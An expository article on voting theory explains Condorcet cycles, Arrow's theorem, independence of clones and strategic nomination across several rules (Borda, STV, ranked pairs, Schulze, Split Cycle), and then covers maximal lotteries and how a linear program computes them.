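# Maximal Lotteries and Independence of Clones

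## What goes wrong when a majority chooses among three or more candidates?

A maximal lottery is a voting rule that elects a candidate by chance, with probabilities that come from the equilibrium of a two-player game. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Theorists value it partly for its independence of clones, which means that if near-copies of one candidate join the race and every voter ranks the copies side by side, every other candidate's chance of winning stays the same. Majority voting gives a clear answer with two candidates, unless they tie, but it may not with three or more. Without this problem, few people would consider electing anyone by chance.

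### Ballots, margins and the Condorcet winner

Most elections ask each voter for a single name and elect whoever collects the most votes. Because the ballots don't record how voters rank the other candidates, this method, called plurality rule, can elect someone most voters rank last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which the plurality winner has 8 first places, more than anyone else, while the other 13 voters all rank that candidate last.

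Voting theorists therefore usually start from ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. A ranking is transitive, meaning that a voter who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Ranked ballots contain the result of every two-candidate contest, because for any pair x and y we can count the voters who put x higher. The majority margin of x over y, written m(x, y), is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. It lies between −1 and 1, and m(y, x) is −m(x, y).

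Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, arrange these numbers in a majority margin matrix, with one row and one column for each candidate. (They count voters where this definition uses shares, which changes only the scale.) An earlier paper by the same two authors, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), has a small example with 900 voters in three blocs of 300. With letters for the candidates, the first bloc ranks them A, B, C, the second A, C, B and the third B, C, A. Two blocs out of three prefer A to B, so m(A, B) = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The other pairs work the same way:

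| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Every entry in A's row is positive except the zero for A against itself, so A is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), who thought such a candidate should win.

### Condorcet's cycle

Now suppose that the 300 voters of the second bloc swap their top two candidates, so that their ballots read C, A, B. Nothing else changes. A still beats B by two to one and B still beats C by two to one, but now C beats A by two to one as well:

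| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

If each bloc is replaced by a single voter, this is the textbook form of the paradox that Condorcet published in 1785 with a more complicated example. Each of the three voters has a coherent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and whichever candidate is elected, two thirds of the voters would prefer one particular other candidate.

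A committee might try to avoid this problem by voting in rounds, but then the winner depends on the order of the rounds. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. The last candidate to enter always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur with an odd number of voters if the candidates line up on a single scale, such as left to right, and each voter likes candidates less and less moving away from that voter's favourite point in either direction. Majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. The three voters above fit no such scale, because a voter with these preferences never ranks the middle of three candidates last, and here each candidate is last on someone's ballot.

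### Condorcet against Borda

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary, proposed counting points instead. With three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its last, and the highest total wins. An election with 81 voters, which Condorcet himself devised, separates the two approaches:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
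| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule elects B, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33, because a Borda score equals the total number of votes a candidate would receive across all the pairwise contests. B loses to A by one vote but beats C by 69 to 12, a bigger win than A's. Both winners can be found from the same margin matrix. The Condorcet winner's row has no negative entries, while the Borda winner's row has the largest sum.

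Condorcet concluded more generally that any scheme that awards more points for a first place than for a second must put B ahead of A in this example, because A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first places and 31 second places.

The mathematician Donald Saari has used the same 81 ballots to argue for B. Thirty of the voters form a cycle, with ten each ranking the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Three more form a cycle in the opposite direction. Saari holds that voters in such symmetrical patterns cancel out, and among the remaining 48, B beats A by 28 to 20. The dispute is over whether to count the thirty. Of these, 20 prefer A to B and only 10 prefer B to A, and without that surplus A would lose to B. Someone who thinks that only opinions about A and B bear on the choice between them will count the surplus, while someone who thinks that C's place on the ballots matters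 too may well discard it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate is unsettled, with serious scholars on both sides.

### Arrow's theorem and the turn to lotteries

For more than a century and a half, theorists argued like this, one rule and one example at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, turned the question round: he wrote down what a reasonable rule should do and asked which rules do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

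- The rule can handle any combination of rankings that voters submit.
- Its result is always a ranking of the alternatives, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- No single voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences become the group's whatever the others think.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the voters rank x against y. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

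Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second, because of cycles. Borda's rule fails the fifth. Suppose a ballot's four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, one voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 and A wins with 10, although no voter has changed the order of A and B. The example also shows how a voter can benefit from an insincere ballot. Borda reportedly replied to this complaint that he had meant his scheme for honest people.

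One response to the theorem is to restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle, as Black did. Another is to ask voters for grades instead of rankings. A third is to keep the rankings but let the group choose a lottery, which is a probability distribution over candidates. Condorcet's cycle suggests this approach. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots in a different order, so a rule that favours no voter and no candidate has no basis for picking any one of the three. It can, however, give each of them a one-in-three chance. A lottery can also describe a division of time or money.

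*A Game Theory Toolkit for Voting Rules*, a 2026 survey by Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and Kangning Wang in the computer science newsletter SIGecom Exchanges, traces this step to Germain Kreweras. In 1965, he ended a short paper, mainly about Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem, by remarking that game theory removes the difficulty once mixtures of candidates are available. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang acknowledge that choosing leaders by chance can feel unsettling, and note that ancient Athens filled many public offices by lot.

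Allowing lotteries is not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility theorem. Brandl and Brandt showed in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) that, on a suitable domain of preferences over lotteries, Arrow's other conditions become compatible if transitivity is not required. Only one rule that treats all voters alike then satisfies them, and it compares any two lotteries by the pairwise majority margins. Comparisons between lotteries can therefore still form a cycle. But to decide, a group needs only a lottery that no other lottery beats, not a complete ranking. A result from game theory guarantees that such a lottery exists.

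### Rock-paper-scissors and the minimax theorem

A zero-sum game is a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar case. Both players choose a gesture at the same moment; rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If the loser pays the winner one coin, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
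|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a fixed choice of one row or column, such as "always rock". A mixed strategy chooses among the pure strategies at random, with a set probability for each. A pair of strategies, one per player, is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because for any two gestures at least one player would have done better with a different one.

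Rock-paper-scissors does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which both players choose each gesture with probability 1/3. Against this mix, every gesture wins, loses and draws equally often, so its expected payoff is zero and neither player gains by switching. An opponent can exploit any other mix. For example, a player who shows rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of a quarter of a coin per round to an opponent who always shows paper.

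The probabilities are equal because the stakes are equal. If rock's win over scissors pays two coins and the other wins still pay one, the equilibrium mix becomes 1/4 rock, 1/4 scissors and 1/2 paper. The extra probability goes to paper, which beats rock, rather than to rock. Against this mix, every gesture earns zero on average. Rock, for example, loses one coin half the time and wins two coins a quarter of the time.

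It helps to ask what a player loses by having to commit first. With pure strategies the loss is plain: announce "rock" and the opponent answers "paper". Now let the player announce only the probabilities, with the draw still to come. Someone who announces 1/3 for each gesture gives nothing away, as no reply does better than break even. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds far beyond rock-paper-scissors. Write E(p, q) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mix p and the column player uses the mix q. The minimax theorem states that in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies

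max over p of (min over q of E(p, q)) = min over q of (max over p of E(p, q)).

On the left, the row player commits first and the column player chooses the most damaging reply; on the right, the order is reversed. The two sides are equal, and their shared number is called the value of the game. A mix that guarantees the row player at least this value and a column player's mix that limits the row player to at most this value together form an equilibrium.

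In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options and payoffs, the value must be zero. If one player had a mix that guaranteed an average profit, the other could use the same mix, but they cannot both profit because the game is zero-sum. So each player has a mix that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

Condorcet's cycle has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. If A is rock, B is scissors and C is paper, the cycle's margin matrix is the payoff table above with every entry divided by three. Brandl and Brandt read every margin matrix, with or without a cycle, as the payoff matrix of a symmetric zero-sum game in which each player picks a candidate and earns that candidate's margin over the opponent's pick. By von Neumann's theorem, there is always a mix of candidates, called a maximal lottery, whose expected margin against any single candidate is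 zero or more.

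## What is a clone, and which voting rules can clones upset?

Under many voting rules, nominating another candidate can change the winner even when the newcomer closely resembles someone already running. The economist Nicolaus Tideman found this out at the age of twelve, when he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend, Charlotte, as well. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with this story and then defines a property of voting rules that prevents this tactic from working.

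### Clone sets and Tideman's two conditions

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, that every voter ranks next to each other, with no other candidate between two members or tied with a member. Voters may rank the members in different orders.

Whether candidates are clones depends only on the ballots. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, justified the name with a spatial model in which each candidate is a point and voters judge candidates by distance. If two candidates are at the same point, no voter has a reason to rank a third between them. But two quite different politicians are also clones if no voter happens to rank another candidate between them. With a single voter and at least three candidates, any two candidates ranked next to each other are clones.

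A rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever one member of a clone set leaves the race:

- Some member of the clone set wins before the departure if and only if some remaining member wins after it.
- A candidate outside the set wins before the departure if and only if that candidate wins after it.

Let V(S) be the set of winners when the candidates in S run, let A be the full field, and let C be a clone set that contains x. The first condition is that C ∩ V(A) is non-empty exactly when (C∖{x}) ∩ V(A∖{x}) is non-empty. The second is that every y outside C is in V(A) exactly when it is in V(A∖{x}). This is the 1989 formulation. Tideman's original wording of the first condition, taken literally, would require every clone to win if one of them does.

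The same conditions apply when a clone is added rather than removed. They leave open which clone wins, so a new clone may displace a winner from its own set, but not one from outside it. For a rule that elects by lottery, the natural counterpart is that each candidate outside the set keeps exactly the same probability of winning, and the clones share the probability their set had before.

### Splitting, teaming and crowding

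Suppose that 62 of 100 voters prefer A to B. With only these two candidates, A wins 62 to 38. Then A′ enters, and the ballots become:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 28 | A, A′, B |
| 34 | A′, A, B |
| 38 | B, A, A′ |

A and A′ are side by side on every ballot, so they form a clone set. Under plurality rule, B now wins with 38 votes to 34 for A′ and 28 for A, although 62 voters rank B last. Voting theorists call this vote splitting. If either clone withdraws, the other beats B.

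Borda's rule has the opposite weakness. Go back to the two-candidate race, which A wins under Borda's rule by 62 points to 38, and let B's supporters nominate a B′ whom every voter places directly below B:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 62 | A, B, B′ |
| 38 | B, B′, A |

A now has 2 × 62 = 124 points, while B has 62 + 2 × 38 = 138 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Each of B's supporters now puts B two points ahead of A instead of one, because B′ is ranked between them, while A's supporters still put A only one point ahead. This effect is usually called teaming. If B's side makes up a share s of the electorate and adds k clones of this kind, B wins as soon as s(k + 1) exceeds 1 − s, so a minority of 10% needs nine extra candidates.

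The clone that makes B win the Borda election would not change the result under plurality rule, because no voter ranks it first. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, proved that plurality is the only rule that ignores clones ranked directly below the original by every voter, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and, when two electorates have winners in common, elects exactly those winners from the combined electorate. Plurality can be affected by clones once voters disagree about which of the two is better. Goto also showed what happens when a fixed fraction of voters, more than none and less than all, prefers the original to the clone. If elections can have four or more candidates, the only rule awarding fixed points for each place on the ballot that always keeps the original winners is the one that gives every place the same points, and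 so elects everybody.

Adding clones can also change the winner from one candidate outside the clone set to another, which is known as crowding. This can happen under Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by pairwise wins minus pairwise losses. Suppose there are four voters, one with the ranking A, B, C, one with B, C, A and two with C, A, B. C beats A, A beats B, and B ties with C, so C wins with a score of 1 to A's 0 and B's −1. If two clones of B are added, A beats all three members of the clone set and rises to 2, while C ties with all three and stays at 1. A then wins, and B and its clones still lose.

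### Strategic nomination

Anyone who understands these effects can try to change the result by putting forward a candidate or persuading one to stay out, which is called strategic nomination. Under plurality rule, it leads similar candidates to press each other to withdraw and gives parties a reason to nominate only one candidate. Tideman granted that parties help prevent vote splitting in this way, but objected that they deny the full electorate a choice among the similar candidates.

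The pressure does not always work. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2022) describes Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne. Plurality ballots do not show whether voters ranked the two Republicans side by side, so we can't be certain that they were clones. But if Dunne had not run and all his supporters had voted for one of the other two, Zimmerman would have needed only about 62% of them to win.

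People sometimes enter extra candidates on purpose. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported on a Republican operative who had recruited drifters and homeless people to run for the Green Party and admitted they might take votes from the Democrats. In India in 2014, the Bharatiya Janata Party politician Chandu Lal Sahu faced ten independents who shared his name. Running candidates with the same name relies on voters marking the wrong one, and no counting method can fully protect against that.

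Recruiting a convincing double of a politician is hard. Clones are much cheaper when the "candidates" are products in a survey, or proposals that anyone can resubmit with small changes. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, took the point of view of a campaign manager who can replace candidates with clones, but cannot control how voters order the clones among themselves. They assumed that each voter orders them at random and asked when the manager can make a favourite win, counting a tie for first place as a win:

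- Under plurality rule, if clones are free, the manager can push the chance of success as close to 1 as desired for any candidate with at least one first place. It takes enough clones of every stronger rival that hardly any of them collects more than one vote. Success is never certain, because all voters might order the clones the same way.
- Under the veto rule, which elects whoever has the fewest last places, any candidate can win with certainty. With more clones of the favourite than there are ballots that rank the favourite last, at least one clone is last on nobody's ballot.
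- Under plurality with a runoff between the top two, cloning can elect a candidate who loses to every rival. Elkind and her co-authors give an example with 17 voters in which C has 8 first places, three rivals have 3 each, and everyone who does not rank C first ranks C last. C reaches the runoff and loses it 8 to 9. If C has a clone and the 8 voters split evenly, both reach the runoff with 4 votes each, and one of them must win.

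Under Borda's rule, the best way to help a candidate may be to clone a different one. In one example, A leads C by 9 points to 8, and all four voters rank B directly below C. If B is replaced with three clones, C wins by 16 points to 15, however the voters order the clones.

Elkind and colleagues proved that finding the cheapest cloning plan is NP-hard for Borda's rule when clones of different candidates have different costs. This means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as elections grow. If each ballot gives one point to each of its top k candidates, with k at least 2, even deciding whether cloning could possibly help is NP-hard. This hardness is weak protection, because it concerns the worst cases, and under Borda's rule the difficulty disappears when all clones cost the same and the manager needs only some chance of success. A rule that is independent of clones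 removes the opportunity to manipulate the election by cloning.

### Why Condorcet's approach is not enough

Tideman checked thirteen existing rules and found only two that were independent of clones. Several of the rules that failed always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. One of these, minimax, came close to passing. It elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest. A player in the game whose payoffs are the majority margins would make the same choice if they had to commit first and could use only pure strategies.

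The minimax rule handles pairs of clones, since at least one of the two does not lose to the other and so keeps its old score. But three clones can beat each other in a cycle, which gives each of them a new defeat. Tideman's example has 27 voters and a clone set of W, X and Y. W beats X by 9 votes, X beats Y by 13 and Y beats W by 5. The only outsider, Z, loses to each of them by 3 votes, while the worst defeats of W, X and Y are by 5, 9 and 13. Minimax therefore elects Z. If W drops out, X beats both remaining rivals and wins. Tideman concluded that a rule independent of clones must ignore the size of the majorities among clones when it decides between a clone and an outsider.

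He did not think this ruled out the minimax rule in practice. Its known failures require a cycle among the clones, which he considered very unlikely, and he suggested that most electorates might reasonably accept the risk for a simpler count. A simulation by Elkind and colleagues gives this some support, at least for an extreme form of the attack. They looked for sets of clones in which each clone has a fellow clone that all voters, or all but one, prefer to it. This happened once in a million trials when five voters ranked 20 clones at random, and never with seven voters.

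### Four rules that withstand clones

Tideman considered adding a preliminary step to any voting rule that would reduce each set of clones to one candidate, but he rejected this as incoherent. The step would apply to one collection of ballots and not to another that differs only slightly, so the outcome could change abruptly between them. He wanted a rule that handles clones without a separate step to find them.

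Single transferable vote (STV), which Tideman calls the alternative vote when it fills a single seat, chooses a winner by elimination. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. The Australian House of Representatives has used the method since the early twentieth century. In the example with 28, 34 and 38 voters, A drops out first, all 28 ballots pass to A′, and A′ beats B by 62 to 38.

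The same thing happens with any clone set, because an eliminated clone's ballots go to another clone as long as one remains. The last remaining clone therefore holds all the votes it would have held if the others had never run. This argument is a complete proof except for the handling of ties. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer showed that STV is the only rule that satisfies an independence-of-clones property among those that score candidates by their places on the ballots and repeatedly drop the lowest scorer.

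STV has two serious costs. It can pass over a Condorcet winner, and the example already contains such a case. A beats B by 62 to 38 and beats A′ by 66 to 34, since B's supporters also prefer A to A′, but A has the fewest first places and drops out first. STV can also punish a candidate for gaining support:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, C |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |

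C drops out with 5 first-place votes, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to the top of their ballots, B has only 4 first-place votes and drops out instead of C. Those four ballots go to C, which beats A by 9 to 8, so A loses because two voters ranked it higher.

The other rule that passed Tideman's check, proposed by the political theorist Thomas Schwartz, avoids both problems but declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. Tideman therefore designed ranked pairs, which sorts the pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and accepts them one by one, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is the candidate at the top of the resulting ranking. In the election with W, X, Y and Z, the rule accepts X over Y (13 votes) and W over X (9), skips Y over W (5) because it would close the cycle, and then accepts the three wins over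 Z. W is elected, or X if W withdraws, and Z does not win in either case.

The reason is that all members of a clone set have the same margin against any given outsider, so the procedure considers their wins and losses against that outsider together. Majorities inside the set affect only the order of its members. In 1987, Tideman could prove independence only for elections without certain ties, and he invited others to prove the remaining case or find a counterexample.

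He and T. M. Zavist found a counterexample two years later, with nine voters and seven candidates, of whom B and B′ are clones. Ten pairs of candidates tie with a margin of 3 votes, and the original rule elected every candidate who could win under some ordering of those pairs. One ordering places B near the top of the ranking and B′ near the bottom. F beats A directly, but a chain of accepted majorities through B′ puts A above F, and A wins. Without B′, no ordering elects A. Zavist and Tideman repaired the rule by using one voter's ballot to settle the ties. The repaired rule orders tied pairs first by the higher candidate in each pair on that ballot, and then by the other candidate. Because that voter also ranks the clones next to each other, the procedure can no longer separate them in the ranking. With this change, ranked pairs is independent of clones in every case.

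Schulze's rule, proposed by Markus Schulze in 1997 and used by the Spanish town of Silla for its referendums, compares candidates by paths. A path from X to Y is a sequence of candidates in which each has a majority over the next, and its strength is the smallest margin along it. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path back. *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Complete Case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009) explains that these comparisons never form a cycle, and lists clone consistency among the properties of the ranking. Clones cannot strengthen a path between two outsiders, because a path that enters the clone set at one member and leaves from another could leave directly from the first, with the same margin and one fewer step.

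Split Cycle, a more recent rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, disregards the narrowest victory in each majority cycle and elects every candidate with no remaining defeats. It withstands clones for much the same reason as Schulze's rule: a clone set creates no new way of closing a cycle with strong links between outsiders. Its drawback is that it can elect several winners even when no two margins are equal. In Tideman's 27-voter election, Split Cycle and Schulze's rule both elect W, as ranked pairs does.

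### A weaker demand than independence of irrelevant alternatives

Arrow's independence condition concerns how the group ranks two candidates. For a rule that only picks winners, the most similar condition is that removing a losing candidate never changes the result. Théo Delemazure's *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) calls this independence of losers and describes it as already very strong.

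No rule that follows the majority with two candidates and always names a single winner can guarantee that removing a losing candidate leaves the winner unchanged. In Condorcet's cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the rule elects A. If B then withdraws, C wins, because a majority prefers C to A. The same argument applies if the rule elects B or C.

Zavist and Tideman presented independence of clones as the part of the broader requirement that can be kept. It applies only when the candidate removed is a clone, and Condorcet's cycle has no clones, since for each pair of candidates some voter ranks the third between them. This restriction makes the property achievable but limits its protection. The guarantee no longer applies if even one voter ranks an outsider between two candidates whom all the others rank together, and exact clones are rare in practice.

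### Composition consistency

Independence of clones covers when a clone set wins, but not which of its members should win. Composition consistency, a stronger property, covers both. Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced it in 1996, apparently without knowing of Tideman's work.

A voting rule is composition consistent if a two-stage count always produces the same winners as an ordinary count, however the candidates are divided into groups. Each group must be either a clone set or a single candidate. The first stage replaces each group with one stand-in and applies the rule to the stand-ins. The second stage applies the rule to the members of the winning group, using the same ballots with all other candidates deleted. If several groups tie, the second stage is done separately for each. Composition consistency implies independence of clones, because the number of members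 in a group does not affect the contest between groups.

STV fails this test on the 100 ballots with A, A′ and B. The pair A and A′ beats B by 62 to 38, and within the pair A beats A′ by 66 to 34, so the two-stage winner is A. An ordinary STV count elects A′ because the 38 ballots that favour B stay with B to the end, and the count never uses their preference for A over A′.

Schulze's rule and Split Cycle fail in a subtler way. Consider 21 voters and a clone set of A and A′:

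| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | A and A′, then B, then C |
| 6 | B, then C, then A and A′ |
| 7 | C, then A and A′, then B |

The pair A and A′ beats B by 9 votes, B beats C by 7, and C beats the pair by 5. Both rules choose the pair because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. Within the pair, A beats A′ by 11 votes to 10.

In an ordinary count, Schulze's rule compares the strongest paths between A and A′, where a path is as strong as its weakest link. The path from A′ to B to C to A has strength 5, as does the path from A to B to C to A′. Both are stronger than A's direct majority of 1 over A′, so A and A′ tie. They also tie under Split Cycle, which discards A's victory over A′ because it is the narrowest in the cycle from A to A′ to B to C and back to A. Ranked pairs first accepts the clones' wins over B by 9 and B's win over C by 7, then skips C's wins over the clones and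 accepts A's win over A′. It elects A alone, as it would in two stages.

The version with the tie-breaking ballot is composition consistent in general. Zavist and Tideman's proof shows why, because it splits every winning ranking into two rankings that the rule could have produced separately: one of the clones among themselves, and one of the whole field with a single clone in place of the set.

Independence of clones guarantees that a party won't lose a seat to an opponent by nominating an extra candidate, but the opponent can still affect which of the party's nominees wins. Under STV, B has no chance of winning, yet B's candidacy helps A′, who would lose to A by 34 votes to 66 in a two-way race. Under a composition-consistent rule, B's presence would not affect the choice between A and A′.

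### When candidates do not trust the rule

Independence of clones does little good if candidates do not believe that a rule has it. A candidate may still withdraw for fear of splitting the vote, or to avoid being blamed for splitting it by supporters who do not follow the mathematics. Berker and colleagues therefore asked when independence of clones is obvious. They adapted the idea from auction theory, where an auction can be proof against false bids even though bidders cannot see that it is.

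Their test imagines a witness who sees every step of the count but can do only a small, fixed amount of reasoning. A rule passes if one can present its count as a series of rounds that let this witness verify that clones do no harm. STV and ranked pairs pass, but Schulze's rule fails. An STV count shows an eliminated clone's ballots moving to another clone, whereas finding a Schulze winner requires comparing path strengths among all the candidates.

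This is a different question from composition consistency, which STV fails. Under a composition-consistent rule, officials could announce the winning group before asking its members whether they want to withdraw. This would reassure those members that staying in the race cannot help anyone outside the group.

When a composition-consistent rule uses a lottery, a candidate's probability of winning must be the product of the probabilities from the two stages. If a clone set wins the contest between groups with probability 1/2, and A wins within the set with probability 3/4, then A must win the full election with probability 3/8. Maximal lotteries also meet this requirement.

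## What is a maximal lottery, and how is it found?

In their survey in SIGecom Exchanges, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang explain the maximal lottery through a bet between two gamblers. Each gambler names a candidate without knowing the other's choice. A random voter then picks the better of the two candidates, and the gambler who named that candidate wins. If both named the same candidate, they toss a coin.

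When there is a Condorcet winner, a gambler should name that candidate, because that name wins the bet more than half the time against any other. In a majority cycle, every candidate loses to some other candidate by a majority, so a gambler who keeps naming A will lose money to an opponent who notices. The gambler should instead draw the name at random from a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that leaves the opponent no profitable reply.

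### Definition and existence

Let p be a lottery that gives candidate x the probability p_x, let q be another lottery, and let M be the majority margin matrix with entries m(x, y). Draw one candidate from p and, independently, one from q. The average margin of the first over the second is the expected majority margin of p over q:

p′Mq = Σ_x Σ_y p_x q_y m(x, y).

In the bet, p′Mq is the first gambler's chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A lottery p is maximal if p′Mq ≥ 0 for every lottery q, so a gambler who uses it is at least as likely to win as to lose. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes maximal lotteries as "probabilistic Condorcet winners".

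To determine whether p is maximal, it is enough to check it against each single candidate instead of all the infinitely many lotteries q. The expected margin of p over q is a weighted average of p's expected margins over the individual candidates, so it can't be negative if none of those margins is negative. So p is maximal exactly when Σ_x p_x m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every candidate y.

A maximal lottery always exists, by the minimax theorem and the symmetry of the game. The margin matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning m(y, x) = −m(x, y), so p′Mq = −q′Mp and the game has the same value v for both gamblers. Because the game is zero-sum, its value to the second gambler is also −v, so v = 0. By the minimax theorem, some lottery p secures this value, so its expected margin over every lottery q is at least 0.

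Any lottery p has an expected margin of zero against itself. This margin is the average of p's expected margins against the candidates in its support, weighted by their probabilities under p. If p is maximal, none of those margins is negative, so all of them must be zero. A maximal lottery can therefore have a positive expected margin only against candidates outside its support.

A Condorcet winner always receives probability 1. If A beats every other candidate, the others all contribute negative terms to the condition for A, and the sum can only reach zero if all their probabilities are zero. With two candidates, the maximal lottery is therefore ordinary majority rule, and a candidate with 51% of the votes is certain to win. Random dictatorship, by contrast, is proportional. It draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, so the same candidate would win with probability 51%. Peter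 Fishburn and William Gehrlein found in 1977 that, for two candidates, majority rule gives voters more satisfaction on average than random dictatorship.

Before the draw, there is no alternative, or lottery over alternatives, that voters on average prefer to the maximal lottery. This guarantee does not extend to the candidate drawn, because in a cycle, whichever candidate the lottery selects, a majority prefers a particular other one.

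### Five voters and a cycle

The survey's main example has five voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 3 votes to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. This example keeps the margins in votes for simplicity. Dividing them all by five would turn them into shares without changing which lotteries are maximal.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
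|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Margin of B | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Margin of C | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Each column gives one condition on the lottery:

- Against A: p_C − p_B ≥ 0.
- Against B: p_A − 3p_C ≥ 0.
- Against C: 3p_B − p_A ≥ 0.

So p_C ≥ p_B ≥ p_A/3 ≥ p_C. Because the chain starts and ends with p_C, all three quantities must be equal. The probabilities add up to 1, so A gets 3/5 and B and C get 1/5 each.

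To check this, suppose the opponent always names B. The gambler names A three fifths of the time and then wins with three voters out of five. One fifth of the time the gambler also names B, and the coin decides. In the remaining fifth the gambler names C, whom only one voter in five prefers to B. The chance of winning is 9/25 + 1/10 + 1/25 = 1/2.

A comes out far ahead because B beats C by a wide margin. Only C beats A, so an opponent who wants to exploit a gambler who often names A has to name C, and risks a heavy loss if the gambler names B instead. A therefore gets the highest probability even though B has the biggest victory and would win under Borda's rule, with 6 points to A's 5 and C's 4.

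The same reasoning solves every cycle of three. Let A beat B by r votes, B beat C by s and C beat A by t. The three conditions become p_C ≥ (r/t)p_B, p_B ≥ (t/s)p_A and p_A ≥ (s/r)p_C. The three factors multiply to 1, so again the chain closes and all the inequalities are equalities. The solution is

p_A : p_B : p_C = s : t : r.

In words, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

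### The linear program

With more candidates, it may not be obvious which of them belong to the support, and trying every combination would take too long. A linear program finds the lottery directly. This is a problem of making a linear expression as large as possible subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it quickly. The unknowns are the probabilities and a number v, the margin that the lottery guarantees:

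maximise v, subject to

- Σ_x p_x m(x, y) ≥ v for every candidate y,
- Σ_x p_x = 1,
- p_x ≥ 0 for every candidate x.

By the argument above, the largest possible v is 0, and any p that reaches it is a maximal lottery. An election with ten candidates has eleven unknowns and 21 conditions. The number of voters doesn't change this, because the votes are used only to compute the margins.

The time needed to compute a maximal lottery grows at most as a fixed power of the number of candidates. By contrast, finding the winner is NP-hard under several other attractive voting rules. Still, Felix Brandt and Felix Fischer showed in 2008 that, for maximal lotteries, deciding whether a candidate has positive probability is, loosely speaking, at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, even if every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

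### When there is only one maximal lottery

If two candidates have exactly half the votes each, every lottery between them is maximal. The survey in SIGecom Exchanges gives a less obvious example with six voters. Three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 2 votes and B beats C by 4, but A and C tie. The condition against A requires B to have probability 0, and the condition against B requires A to be at least twice as likely as C. Every lottery that gives A a probability of at least 2/3, and C the rest, is therefore maximal.

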